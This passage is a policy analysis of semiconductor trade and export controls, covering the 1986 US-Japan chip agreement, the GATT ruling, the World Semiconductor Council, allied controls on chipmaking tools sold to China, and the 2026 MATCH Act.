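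The two governments signed a broader five-year deal on 2 September 1986, the *Arrangement concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986). The United States suspended the DRAM and EPROM cases. In return, Japanese producers reported their costs to the Commerce Department, which set a minimum price for each firm every quarter. Firms with lower costs got lower minimums, so they could still undercut their rivals. MITI also agreed to monitor the costs and export prices of other chips, including microprocessors, and to prevent sales to the United States below each firm's fair value.

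The terms on third countries were much vaguer. Japan agreed only to "monitor, as appropriate" the costs and prices of chips sold there. American officials took this as a promise to stop dumping everywhere, but MITI later denied making one. Both governments also said they would avoid policies that stimulated "inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity".

Japan promised in the main text to encourage its companies to buy foreign chips, but the market-share figure appeared only in a secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). In it, Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would reach "slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market in five years. Japan welcomed this and considered it achievable, but said the outcome would depend on competition and on the efforts of buyers and sellers. Irwin points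 out that secrecy hurt the American side more, because Washington treated the figure as a commitment but could not produce the letter in public to prove it.

### Enforcement, tariffs and the GATT ruling

MITI had no legal power to set chip prices or output, so it relied on persuasion and on the export licences it issued for CoCom to keep technology from communist states. GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988) describes the method. From November 1986, officials who screened chip exports for CoCom also checked their prices, in order to support chip prices in friendly countries. In January 1987, MITI lowered the value above which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen. Applications almost doubled, and some took months. MITI also issued quarterly forecasts of supply and demand and urged firms to adjust production to match.

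At first many firms ignored MITI. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. Irwin reports that about 25,000 chips fitted in a car boot, so a $2 price difference per chip could save the buyer more than $40,000 a trip. In February 1987 MITI told producers to cut DRAM output by 10%. The following month, the CIA lured Hong Kong sales agents of the Japanese firm Oki Electric into selling DRAMs below the minimum price. American negotiators then showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts.

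On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His administration attributed $135 million of this to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market share. The tariffs led Japanese firms to follow MITI's instructions more closely. The United States lifted the tariffs tied to dumping by November but kept the rest until 1991.

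The European Community had meanwhile complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization (WTO). It argued that the US and Japanese governments were raising the price of chips for European buyers. Article XI of GATT forbids almost all restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes. Japan replied that its requests to companies were not legally binding and that firms had chosen to limit exports in their own interest.

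The GATT panel asked whether firms had sufficient reason to comply with the requests, and whether the restriction depended essentially on government action. Producers knew that their government had given Washington an undertaking, they had to report their costs and prices, and MITI repeated its requests when they did not comply. In March 1988 the panel concluded that this was in effect an export control and breached Article XI, as did licensing delays of up to three months. It rejected the Community's other main claim, that Japan was favouring American chips in its home market. Sales in Japan of chips from other foreign sources had grown faster than sales of American chips. The Community had not challenged CoCom's controls themselves, so the ruling did not affect licensing for security purposes.

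Japan separated price checks from CoCom licensing in November 1987. In March 1989, it said it would collect the prices of chips exported to third countries only after the chips had left Japan (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). Later that year, the European Community negotiated its own minimum prices with Japan.

### Prices, market shares and Korean entry

The Commerce Department based its first minimum prices on old production data, and by late September 1986 the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. The price fell when better data arrived, but a larger rise followed, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, a stage when DRAM prices normally fell. Other countries had felt the effect sooner. Singapore told the GATT panel that DRAM prices had risen from $1.80 to at least $2.70, and that deliveries that once took four to six weeks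 could now take three months.

Japanese producers profited from selling fewer chips at higher prices. Irwin cites market analysts who estimated that these producers made $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit DRAMs alone in 1988. The agreement did not bring American firms back into DRAM. In 1989 several of them planned a joint producer called U.S. Memories, but the plan collapsed within months, partly because large buyers such as Apple would not commit to buying its chips.

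The foreign share of Japan's chip market was 8.5% just before the agreement and 13.4% in early 1991, far short of the target. Tech Monitor reported that Japan put the share at 19% because it counted IBM's shipments to its Japanese subsidiary, while the United States excluded those shipments and arrived at 13%.

By then, high memory prices had turned American computer makers against the agreement. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby group in 1989 to oppose it. American trade officials told the group and the SIA to settle their differences, and the two worked out a compromise. The renewed agreement of June 1991 dropped the minimum prices and moved the 20% figure into the published text, with a new deadline at the end of 1992. The two governments added that the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". Foreign firms' share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992,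 to general surprise, and fell to nearly 18% by mid-1993.

South Korean companies could sell at the higher prices without being bound by the agreement. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai had begun moving into memory chips around 1983, before the agreement, but Irwin concludes that it accelerated their progress. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars* also called South Korea a key beneficiary. Samsung's share of the world memory market grew from 1.4% in 1986 to 5.6% in 1988 and 10.2% in 1993. By 1996 South Korea had about 40% of the DRAM market, as much as Japan, and its firms now lead in high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM.

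The United States had a chance to extend the arrangement to these new competitors. Micron filed a dumping complaint against them in 1992, and the Commerce Department's preliminary duties reached 87% for Samsung. South Korea offered to monitor export prices and buy more American chips if Washington suspended the case. Micron preferred the duties and opposed the offer, and the US government did not pursue it. After the Korean firms supplied their cost data, the department cut Samsung's duty to 0.74%.

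### How much the agreement caused

Economists disagree about how much of the rise in prices the agreement caused. Richard Baldwin argues that the price floor forced firms to reduce capacity, raised world prices and turned the market into a cartel. He thinks the Japanese market probably was closed to outsiders, but that the dumping was probably not meant to drive rivals out of business, so the floor suppressed ordinary competition. Kenneth Flamm, who called the policy a "controversial experiment" in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (1993), also emphasises the role of governments. In a passage Irwin quotes, he found that before 1986 Japanese firms had managed to restrain output together only after officials intervened in response to trade friction.

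William Finan, a former Commerce Department official, blamed the industry's usual cycle of shortage and glut. He told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the accord had not seriously disrupted supplies and predicted that prices would ease as new factories opened. Demand was strong because the computer industry was expanding rapidly again. Irwin attributes the price rise mainly to this surge in demand and the production cuts that MITI had induced.

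EPROMs were subject to the same kind of minimum prices as DRAMs, but their prices did not surge in 1988. Several American companies still made EPROMs, and Japanese firms had a much smaller share of that market than of the DRAM market. The price floor alone therefore cannot explain the surge in DRAM prices. It seems to have mattered most where a few firms from one country dominated supply and their government was urging them to produce less. DRAM prices also stayed well above the official minimums after 1989, when MITI was intervening less. Irwin sees this as evidence that the restrictions had made it easier for Japanese firms to collude tacitly.

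Supporters credit the agreement with the recovery of the American chip industry, which regained first place in 1993 with 43% of the world market to Japan's 40%, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Irwin argues that American firms recovered because they moved from memory to microprocessors and custom chips, and that the agreement had little to do with that. The agreement more plausibly contributed to the rise in foreign sales in Japan, which he attributes to pressure from MITI and a larger American presence there. A weak Japanese economy also helped foreign firms reach the target in late 1992.

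The United States had demanded the agreement but gained little from it. Irwin reports rough estimates by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American chip producers gained $260 million and foreign producers gained $835 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion.

### The World Semiconductor Council

The second agreement expired in the summer of 1996. That August, negotiators in Vancouver replaced it with two parallel bodies, one for companies and one for governments. *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector* (Wolff 2022) gives a first-hand account. Alan Wolff, the SIA's lawyer, drafted the industry body's charter with his Japanese counterpart. European officials, suspicious of what the two countries might agree to, waited in another hotel while he kept them informed.

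The European and South Korean industries joined at a meeting in Hawaii in April 1997, and the industry body became the World Semiconductor Council (WSC). Taiwan joined in 1999 under the name Chinese Taipei, and China joined in 2006. The members are national or regional industry associations, and company executives lead their delegations. The council passes its recommendations to the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS), an annual meeting of officials from the same six places. The word "authorities" covers the European Commission and Taiwan. Taiwan, which belonged to neither CoCom nor Wassenaar, has a seat alongside China in a chip forum.

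The council's founders rejected the 1986 approach. Under the charter, the competitiveness of companies and their products should decide who succeeds, without government intervention. To join, a member had to let chips in duty-free. The council's clearest achievements have been on tariffs. In 2006 the six GAMS members agreed to abolish duties on multi-chip packages, which combine several chips in one unit, for imports from every country. The council also helped extend the Information Technology Agreement, a WTO deal that removes tariffs on electronics, to newer types of chip.

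Its members have found subsidies much harder to deal with. In 2017 GAMS adopted guidelines under which support for chipmakers should be transparent and should not discriminate against foreigners or create commercially unjustified capacity. Members must consult when another member asks about a support measure, but Wolff stresses that the guidelines as a whole are not binding. They did not prevent a wave of new spending, including the $52 billion American CHIPS Act of 2022.

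Even the exchange of information has slowed. The World Semiconductor Council (2026) reports that it and GAMS examined 42 support programmes in two rounds, and that a third round, covering 12 more, began in 2023. Governments discussed those 12 programmes in 2024 and 2025 but planned no workshop on subsidies for their October 2026 meeting in Sapporo. They could not agree on what counts as support, and the council asked them to decide whether the exchange should continue.

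Neither body has become a place to negotiate security controls. The council's June 2026 statement has sections on skills, pollution, patents, counterfeits, encryption, tariffs and subsidies, but none on export controls. The closest it comes to the subject is a remark that government policies have sometimes made supply chains more vulnerable.

The council's membership and purpose largely explain this. Chinese companies take part as equals, although China is the main target of the controls. Nanxiang Chen of China's Yangtze Memory Technologies chaired the council's meeting in Qingdao (World Semiconductor Council, 2025). The United States had put the company on its Entity List in December 2022. Members have also committed to open markets without discrimination, whereas export controls discriminate by design. Competition law limits what rival companies may arrange among themselves, so a lawyer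 attends the council's meetings. On the government side, the European Commission represents the EU, but the Dutch government decides on licences for ASML's machines.

The industry's interests have changed too. Chipmakers led the campaign against Japan in the 1980s, but *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War with China* (Bown 2020) describes them as reluctant participants in the later conflict, which it calls "someone else's fight".

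## Dutch, Japanese and US controls on chipmaking tools since 2019

The World Semiconductor Council does not deal with export controls, so governments have negotiated them elsewhere. Their most developed effort concerns chipmaking tools, which the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict. It began with a single Dutch licence in 2019. By early 2025 the three states had similar control lists, partly through agreement and partly through American pressure, but each still applied its own law. The controls appear to have kept EUV lithography machines out of China, but Chinese factories still bought hundreds of older DUV machines and have used some to make AI chips.

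### From one licence to the October 2022 rules

In 2019 American officials pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from making its first sale of an EUV machine to China. CSIS reports that they showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence on the dangers. The government let ASML's export licence lapse. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, an article by the Dutch technology news site IO+ (2026), describes this as a last-minute block on the sale. A Dutch defence ministry memo of October 2020 gave the government a reason of its own, concluding that further exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO member more likely to have to defend itself against advanced weapons one day.

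The Dutch could refuse the licence without a new law because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. That list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or that can print features of 45 nanometres or less according to a set formula. It does not cover the best DUV machines, which use light of exactly 193 nanometres and, by the formula, cannot print features as small as 45 nanometres. The formula ignores multi-patterning, in which a factory exposes the same layer several times to print finer lines than a single exposure allows.

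In October 2022 the United States acted alone and went much further. Its new rules aimed to stop Chinese companies from making processors at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with 128 or more layers. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the rules treated two groups of tools differently. Eleven types of machine were useful only for advanced chips and had no foreign substitute. Exporters needed a licence to send these anywhere in China, and BIS would presume denial for Chinese-owned factories but judge many foreign-owned ones case by case. Machines that can make both old and new generations of chips needed a licence only if the receiving factory made advanced chips. In CSIS's example, the Chinese foundry SMIC could still equip its 28-nanometre factories with such machines, but not its 14-nanometre ones.

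The United States acted before its allies because Chinese firms were already buying tools as fast as they could, and because it wanted to show that it would bear costs itself before asking others to. The risk was that Dutch and Japanese companies would backfill by selling China substitutes for the American tools. They had little reason to spend billions developing machines in categories that American firms dominated, but closing the Chinese market to those firms might have given them one. CSIS estimated that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

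### The 2023 understanding

In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding" because details remained open. The three governments published nothing, probably to discourage Chinese retaliation. People familiar with the talks told CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China and to prevent their companies from selling it substitutes for American tools it could no longer buy.

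CSIS inferred that the controls covered immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines but not "dry" ones. Immersion machines print finer detail because they hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. CSIS also expected the Netherlands to rely on an EU provision about weapons of mass destruction, since American officials had stressed that China used advanced chips in nuclear and missile research. The Dutch instead cited Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security.

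Japan and the Netherlands both announced their plans in March 2023. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking tool to its control list, effective 23 July. The Dutch rule took effect in September and required a licence to export ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion models. Neither government named China. Japan's trade minister said, "We do not have one particular country in mind", and his Dutch counterpart called her country's policy "country-neutral". Japan reportedly declined to adopt the US presumption of denial for licence applications.

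The Dutch restrictions did not take full effect until January 2024. In the weeks before, ASML cancelled some shipments of its best DUV machines to China at the US government's request, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

### Two older machines and the December 2024 rule

The Dutch rule left out two of ASML's older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In 2023 the United States extended its own jurisdiction to them, but only for deliveries to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. ASML then needed American permission to send either model to such a factory.

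On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licence for both models. This replaced the American rule, so the Dutch government took over licensing decisions from the US government. TechPowerUp's *Dutch Semiconductor Export Controls Spark Tension with China* reports that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pressuring its allies. The Dutch government can approve sales of the NXT:1980i to China case by case, and it has not published its criteria for deciding which factories may receive one, according to *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026) in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

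On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 companies to its Entity List and extended its foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to listed types of foreign-made tools that contain any American chip. The rule counted a chip as American if a factory made it with American machines, which in practice includes almost every chip in the world.

The United States exempted 33 countries from its rule on foreign-made chipmaking tools, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose own controls applied instead. The exemption depended on where a tool came from. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the rule still covered tools made in South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, including those made by subsidiaries of Dutch and Japanese companies. A Japanese company therefore needed only Japan's permission to ship a tool from Japan, but might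 need a US licence to ship one from its factory in Malaysia.

In January 2025 the Netherlands announced controls on more measuring and inspection equipment, effective that April, and Japan announced plans to add 21 items to its control list. Germany had added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national list in July 2024. But CSIS reports that Germany was reluctant when American officials asked it to block shipments to China of components from Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's machines.

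### South Korean memory

The December 2024 rules did not exempt South Korea, because American officials judged that it lacked equivalent controls. The rules applied US law to South Korean chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), even when a company shipped them from South Korea. CSIS noted that Washington might exempt the country later if it adopted matching controls.

Until August 2024, South Korea's Foreign Trade Act allowed the government to control exports only of items listed by the four multilateral regimes. An amendment that month also permitted controls agreed through "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could include a deal among a few countries like the one in 2023. By March 2025, South Korea had not used this power for advanced chip technology.

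South Korea had more to lose in China than the Netherlands or Japan did. About 60% of its chip exports in 2022, worth $66 billion, went to customers there, including foreign companies such as Apple that assemble products in China. Samsung and SK Hynix had invested more than $20 billion in Chinese factories in 2020 and 2021 alone. Those factories needed American tools, and in October 2022 the US government gave the two companies one-year authorisations to keep buying them.

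HBM also differs from the goods on the Dutch and Japanese lists because it goes directly into an AI chip, whereas a lithography machine, for example, helps a factory make chips for many years. South Korean firms make most of the world's HBM. To restrict China's supply effectively, the United States needed either Seoul's cooperation or jurisdiction over South Korea's HBM exports, and it chose to assert jurisdiction.

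### Three legal systems

The three governments control broadly similar sets of advanced tools, but their laws give them very different powers over customers and services. The comparison below draws on CSIS's study of allied legal authority.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state can list | Any item, for one country or for all | Items on the EU list, plus national additions for public security or human rights | Items on the multilateral lists, plus national additions for international peace and security |
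| Named firms | Entity List, on broad national security and foreign policy grounds | No list under export control law; EU sanctions require unanimity | A list limited to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| Unlisted goods, by use | Includes goods for making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and cyber-surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
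| Servicing | Bars Americans from supporting advanced Chinese factories without a licence, even if the equipment is foreign | Only services linked to weapons of mass destruction or some military uses | Only services linked to weapons of mass destruction |
| Goods made abroad | FDPR | No equivalent | No equivalent |

If a Chinese factory making 7-nanometre chips wants a common type of cleaning machine that is on no control list, an American manufacturer needs a licence to sell it one because of what the factory produces. A Japanese competitor generally does not, unless the sale falls under Japan's rules on weapons or the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR). An American engineer also needs a licence to repair the machine, while Japanese law does not require one for a Japanese engineer.

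In practice the allies have somewhat more control than this suggests. CSIS found no public Dutch or Japanese restrictions aimed at named Chinese chip firms, but the House Select Committee reports that both countries limit exports of certain ASML and Tokyo Electron tools to some customers. A licensing office can do this by refusing licences to sell a listed tool to particular buyers. The Dutch government has also reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply spare parts. Because spare parts are goods, a state can control their export even if its law barely covers servicing by engineers.

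The Netherlands and Japan both used existing laws for their 2023 controls, and Japan's dates from 1949, so weak legal powers explain only part of the difference. CSIS leaves open whether the two allies' earlier hesitation reflected poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will.

### Stockpiling and sales to China

Chinese companies had months of warning before the controls. Their imports of chipmaking tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. In customs data reported by DigiTimes, imports from Japan grew fastest in July 2023, when Japan's controls took effect, and in December. Imports of Dutch lithography equipment were worth $1.1 billion that December, just before the Dutch restrictions began to limit shipments, nearly eleven times as much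 as a year earlier.

Evertiq's *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions* (2024) puts China's imports of chipmaking tools at almost $40 billion in 2023, 14% more than in 2022. Imports rose to $47 billion in 2024, including $14.3 billion from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). Some of this growth would have happened without controls, because China was subsidising new factories for older types of chip. The surges just before each deadline are therefore better evidence of stockpiling than the annual totals.

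The five largest toolmakers sold $38 billion of products and services to China in their 2024 financial years, up 66% from 2022. The House Select Committee obtained the figures from the companies. China accounted for 44% of sales at Tokyo Electron, 42% at Lam Research, 41% at KLA, and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to TrendForce.

The national differences are clearest in sales to restricted companies, meaning Chinese firms on at least one of three US government lists. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to firms that were restricted at the time fell by 56%, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The committee did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

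These figures overstate backfilling, if that means only sales that replaced American ones. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which none of the three American firms makes, so most of its sales did not replace theirs. Tokyo Electron competes directly with all three, so its $1.23 billion is a better upper bound on the finished tools that restricted firms may have bought in place of American ones. Some of those sales would have happened anyway. Kevin Kurland, a former US Commerce Department official, says that European and Japanese suppliers can also provide many of the components that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List can no longer buy from American firms.

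American companies still have a large market in China. China's direct imports of tools from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, which republishes a Nikkei Asia analysis. But the three American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. They have moved much of their production to Singapore and Malaysia, and China's imports from those two countries reached record levels.

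### Advanced chips from older machines

When the Dutch government restricted ASML's newest immersion machines, Chinese buyers switched to the NXT:1980i. The House Select Committee found that Chinese orders for that model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. China took 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Its share of dry DUV machines rose from 36% to 64% over the same period.

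In September 2026 the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese-owned factories had imported 343 immersion machines from ASML since 2012. About 270 of them were NXT:1980i models, including roughly 90 bought in 2024 and 89 in 2025. The count excludes foreign-owned factories in China and includes any machines no longer in use. One author, Nicholas Brown, is a former US export control official, and the other, Saif Khan, advised the White House and the Commerce Department on technology. They favour a complete ban on immersion sales to China.

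According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's published accounts. The 2024 figure is still credible, because ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide that year, and 70% of that, the share in the House Select Committee's report, is about 90.

To make 7-nanometre chips on these machines, a factory has to use multi-patterning, in which each exposure must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. The extra steps take time and add errors, so fewer of the finished chips work. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips this way, and Huawei uses chips of that generation in its Ascend AI processors.

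Estimates of Huawei's Ascend chip output vary widely. The US government estimated that the company would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while one outside analysis put production of the Ascend 910C at 800,000. That analysis attributed the higher number to stockpiled components and expected output to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory remained scarce. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights found components made in Taiwan by TSMC in the Ascend 910B. American companies, by comparison, expected to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025, many of them two to four times as powerful as a 910C.

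CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i could support production of more than 100,000 910C-equivalent chips a year if the factory had enough other equipment. At that rate, three machines could print the number of chips forecast for 2026, and China has about 270. Many of them make other products, but a shortage of lithography machines is unlikely to have limited Ascend production. HBM supply and the number of working chips per wafer are more likely constraints.

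### How much the gaps mattered

The House Select Committee and Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* both argue that differences between the three countries' systems weakened the controls. The evidence is strongest on timing. Japan's controls came nine months after the US rules of October 2022, and the Dutch controls came eleven months after them. Chinese companies used that time to buy machines they can run for years.

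Just Security also blames the delay in controlling older immersion models, which needed no Dutch licence until September 2024. But if CTS is right, Chinese factories bought almost as many NXT:1980i machines in 2025, when sales required a licence, as in 2024. The licence requirement allowed the Dutch government to refuse sales, but it seems to have done so sparingly.

The US rule on the NXT:1980i applied only to factories in China that made advanced chips, so a sale to any other factory there was legal under both American and Dutch policy. A company could buy the machine to make older chips, then later move it to an advanced factory or upgrade the whole production line. Full Dutch alignment with the American rules of the time would not have prevented this.

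The same is true of most of the toolmakers' trade. ASML and Tokyo Electron together sold $4.2 billion to restricted firms in 2024, about a ninth of the five companies' total sales to China. That figure excludes several firms that Washington listed only in December 2024, but American companies could also sell to those firms until then. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that Washington restricted later rose by about $2 billion.

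American licensing was also lenient. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020 but presumed denial only for tools uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Over the next four years, one toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates, of which BIS approved 110 and denied 22. Many of the approved tools may have been for older chips. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, was still not on the Entity List when the House Select Committee reported in October 2025, although it was planning to produce HBM at scale.

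The committee does credit the three countries' controls with some success. China's capacity for advanced processors has grown little since 2020, while its share of the market for older chips has risen. The EUV ban is probably the main reason for the slow growth, since without those machines manufacturers need more exposures per layer and waste more chips with each new generation. In 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML whether an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*. Reuters reported in late 2025 that Chinese researchers had built an EUV prototype of their own.

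The controls therefore worked best where only one company supplied a machine and its government refused every sale to China. They worked less well on DUV machines, partly because the allies moved slowly but mostly because all three governments chose to let China keep making older chips. That choice could have worse consequences in future. KrASIA reports that SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei plan large expansions at 7 and even 5 nanometres, for which China already has many of the lithography machines.

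China's new purchases are falling. Its share of ASML's system sales dropped from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 14% in the second quarter of 2026. Stricter licensing, full Chinese warehouses and strong demand from the rest of the world could all have contributed. ASML also says late deliveries of old orders inflated the 2024 figure.

A ban on new sales would not affect the machines already in China, which need parts, software updates and repairs. Chinese factories have begun to upgrade some of these machines with reverse-engineered and grey-market components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Restricting maintenance would put more pressure on the factories than adding more items to the control lists, but servicing is among the weakest areas of Dutch and Japanese export control law. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress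 in April 2026, would press both countries to restrict servicing.

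## The MATCH Act and the dispute over imposed alignment

The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking allies a deadline for adopting controls equivalent to American ones. If an ally missed it, the US Commerce Department would have to apply US law to that country's tools, and to the servicing of machines already in China. The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the bill, but on 3 December 2026 it won the last approval it needed to be included in the annual US defence bill.

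### How the bill would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, and two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their own version on 13 April.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the Commerce and State Departments would have 60 days to list the tools and factories it covers. A tool qualifies if no "country of concern", chiefly China, makes enough of a comparable tool to meet 75% of those countries' demand. A Chinese tool counts as comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to buy it as the market leader's.

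Some tools would go on the list automatically, including all immersion DUV lithography machines, cryogenic etching tools (which work at very low temperatures), and tools for making through-silicon vias (the vertical connections in stacked memory such as HBM). Exporters would need a licence to send a listed tool anywhere in China, and the government's policy would be to refuse it. Existing foreign-owned factories, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt.

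The second list covers every Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, and every factory of five companies, whatever it makes: the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), and Huawei. Chinese toolmakers are also on the list. These factories would lose access to almost everything subject to US export law, including ordinary tools that are on no control list.

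American officials would start talks with allies as soon as the bill became law. By day 150 they would have to certify either that each toolmaking ally had adopted the controls, or that it had not, that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially harm US national security. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards compliance and the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed. They would also have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling in the meantime.

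Under the MATCH Act, an ally's policies would need to have "the same practical effect" as American rules but would not have to copy them. The bill does not define the phrase, but its test is still stricter than the one in the 2024 licence exception for countries with matching controls, which accepts an ally's control list even if the ally's licensing decisions differ from American ones. The Dutch licence requirement for ASML's NXT:1980i would probably fail the bill's test, because Chinese factories appear to have kept buying the machine in large numbers.

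If talks with an ally failed, the Commerce Department would have to issue three sets of rules. It would extend US jurisdiction to listed tools from that country and refuse licences to send them to China. It would require a US licence for servicing equipment in the listed factories. It would also ban exports from that country to those factories of all other items under its jurisdiction. The department could lift these rules once the ally adopted equivalent controls, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened those controls.

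The MATCH Act would rely on much the same legal basis as the December 2024 rule on foreign-made tools. That rule exempts the Netherlands and Japan, but the Act would end the exemption for allies that did not comply.

Suppose SMIC orders an NXT:1980i for a factory that makes 28-nanometre chips. At present the Dutch government can approve the sale. Under the Senate bill, the Netherlands would have to refuse it, however old the chip technology. If it did not, ASML would also need an American licence, which it would not get. A toolmaker that ignored the American rule could face fines, seizure of assets and the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

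### House, Senate and final versions

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as Baumgartner introduced it, had the same deadlines as the Senate bill but reached further in places, covering any factory that a listed company had ever owned. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then replaced it with a softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

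| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Trigger for US rules | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and delay would harm national security | Officials cannot certify that every toolmaking ally has equivalent controls |
| Companies covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, through a reference to an earlier law |
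| Export licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial, which an applicant can try to overcome |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no explicit policy of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House text gives allies more time but leaves American officials less choice when that time runs out. Under the Senate bill, officials could avoid imposing controls by declining to certify that delay was harmful, although the bill does not provide for that outcome. The House text does not require this certification. It also bars officials from using the extension to accept allied controls that fall short of American ones.

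The House text no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, but their factories would still be on the list if they made advanced chips. The ban on ordinary tools would not apply to plants that made only older chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the April revision dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools and kept all the restrictions on immersion lithography.

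Both texts define servicing broadly to include repairs, calibration, training, software updates and remote advice. The House text requires a licence for this work but does not direct officials to refuse it. However, a later clause, directly after one that describes a presumption of denial for exports, has officials certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". A future administration could read that as an instruction to refuse those applications.

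The final text appears to follow the House on this point. Bloomberg journalist Eastland reported on 3 December that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines but would face no outright ban. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, also from December, reports that allies would have eight months to comply, which matches the House's 240 days.

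Even eight months leaves little time. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took about six months to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands about seven, both under existing laws. The Senate's 150 days would have been too short for either. Neither country's export control law covers most servicing, so matching American restrictions might require new legislation. Governments could get some of the same effect sooner by refusing licences for spare parts.

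### The defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April by a vote of 36 to 8, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). The sponsors then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. Congress has passed a defence act every year for at least half a century, which makes it a dependable vehicle for measures that might stall alone. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that three Republican committee chairmen in the House called on 12 November for the defence act to include MATCH. Support grew that month after a scandal at Nvidia over suspected Chinese espionage.

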